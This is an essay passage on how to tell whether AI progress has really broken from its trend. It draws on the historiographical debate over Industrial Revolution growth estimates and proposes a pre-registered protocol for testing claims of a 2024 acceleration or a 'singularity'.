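If that is right, it counts against the executives' declarations, but it also limits what Narayanan can claim, because someone who can't see true progress as it happens can't tell whether it is continuous. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that his framework for AI's effects holds "unless and until" a future discontinuity occurs. The caveat is honest, but people who rely on the framework need to know how to recognize a discontinuity while it is happening.

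Narayanan expects no break because people will keep doing the work that falls between tasks, since nobody can specify it well enough to delegate. Suppose this work takes up a share h of the time a project used to take, and AI does everything else instantly. The project can then go at most 1/h times as fast. That is only twice as fast if h is a half, but if h is a tenth, research could go ten times as fast with a person still involved in every project, which would count as a break under any reasonable test. The bottleneck keeps people in the process, which Narayanan rightly values for safety, but it keeps progress continuous only if h stays large or shrinks slowly.

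### The Industrial Revolution got its name first

Hindsight doesn't always settle such arguments either. French writers were comparing the changes in industry to their political revolution by the 1820s, and the historian Arnold Toynbee made "Industrial Revolution" a standard English term with lectures published in 1884. Nobody had reliable figures for British economic growth at the time. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published what became the standard estimates in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959*, which put growth at about 3 percent a year from 1801 to 1831.

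In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimate of Britain's annual economic growth during the Industrial Revolution to about 2 percent. Population was growing by almost 1.5 percent a year, so estimated growth per person fell from about 1.6 percent to 0.5 percent, and the implied doubling time for income per person rose from 43 years to more than 130.

Much of their revision concerned weights. Cotton grew very quickly but was a small part of the economy for most of the 1700s, so an index that gives it too much weight overstates growth in the whole economy. If cotton grows by 7 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, the total grows by 2.2 percent when cotton's weight is 20 percent, and by 1.3 percent when it is 5 percent. An index of AI ability with too many programming benchmarks has the same problem.

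Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that national totals were the wrong measure. Industrial change was concentrated in regions such as Lancashire, and it involved new ways of organizing work and the labor of women and children, which the national accounts measured badly. They also objected to dividing the economy into a changing modern sector and a static traditional one, because old trades adopted new methods too.

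Berg and Hudson's argument is a good precedent for using local indicators, but it also shows the risk. Moving from national to regional evidence after the national evidence has weakened looks exactly like choosing a metric to save a label. Berg and Hudson had a good answer to that suspicion because they could explain why the national totals would miss the change, and historians could check the regional records independently. Anyone who now says that AI's effects are real but invisible in GDP needs a similar answer.

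The name "Industrial Revolution" remained in use after a revision cut estimated growth per person by two-thirds. Crafts and Harley themselves still thought the economy had been transformed, largely because so many workers had moved out of farming. This suggests that the name was never mainly a claim about the national growth rate.

In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to 1783–1802, when he said investment rose from 5 percent or less of national income to more than 10 percent. Later estimates put investment at about 8 percent in 1801 and above 10 percent some two decades later. Economists could show that Rostow was wrong about the date and the abruptness because he had specified a metric, the size of the change and the period in which it happened. Toynbee's vaguer term has lasted longer, partly because it is harder to disprove.

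### A protocol for claims of a break

Anyone who wants to claim a finding can be as precise as Rostow and add the parts he left out. They write down seven things before looking at the data that will decide the claim, and allow for a verdict of supported, withdrawn or undecided. The numbers below are judgments, and someone else could reasonably choose others, as long as they do so in advance.

| Entry | "AI progress accelerated in 2024" | "AI has entered the singularity" |
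|---|---|---|
| Metric | Best public ECI score | Time for algorithmic efficiency to double |
| Baseline trend | 8.3 points a year, the rate before April 2024 | Constant doubling time when inputs grow as before |
| Date rule | September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning model came out | A date that the claimant names |
| Size | At least 1.5 times the old rate | Each doubling at least 10 percent shorter than the last |
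| Window | Two years | Four doublings |
| Rival explanations | New benchmarks, training aimed at benchmarks, a smooth curve | More staff, more computing power, a lucky run of easy improvements |
| Condition for withdrawal | A rate below 1.25 times the old one | Two doublings in a row no shorter than the one before |

The rule for choosing the 2024 date doesn't use the scores, but it isn't perfectly neutral, because people remember that release partly for the progress that followed. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024 is about 1.7 times the old rate, so the claim meets the test for size.

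However, an analyst who writes the protocol in late 2026 already knows most of the answer. Results that came after Epoch AI found the bend are a fairer test. Its analysis used data up to the end of 2025, when the industry's trend line was at about 156. By mid-November 2026 the best score was 173. After subtracting a point for changes to the index, the gain is about 16 points, while the rate before 2024 would have produced about 7. The faster rate therefore continued in data that could not have influenced the original finding, which supports that finding better than refitting the old scores would.

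The rival explanations narrow the claim. Epoch AI could not date the change precisely or tell whether it was sudden, and its evidence came mostly from programming and mathematics. Faster progress on public benchmarks since 2024 is now a finding, but calling it a break in 2024 is still partly a label, because the evidence for the date and the suddenness is weaker than the evidence for the speedup.

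Neither Altman nor Musk supplied any entries for the singularity column, so more of it has to be filled in. It defines the singularity as a feedback loop, the meaning Bauschard defends, because most of the stronger definitions are already false and the weakest is trivial. A loop that sustains itself should make each doubling of efficiency quicker than the last, even if staff and computing power grow only as fast as before. If four doubling times varied at random, they would get steadily shorter only one time in 24, because they can come in 24 orders. Requiring each to be at least 10 percent shorter than the last makes a false alarm rarer still.

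The test is hard to run because inputs would have to keep growing at their old rate, and no company will limit hiring for a test. An analyst would instead have to estimate how much of each improvement came from extra people and chips, using records like those that Anthropic showed METR but removed from the public report. Without such records the result is inconclusive, which is not the same as a refutation.

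The test would also be slow. If the first doubling took eight months and each of the next three was 10 percent shorter than the one before, all four would take more than two years. By then efficiency would have risen sixteenfold, so anyone who shares Mowshowitz's worry about 2027 would have to decide what to do long before the result came in.
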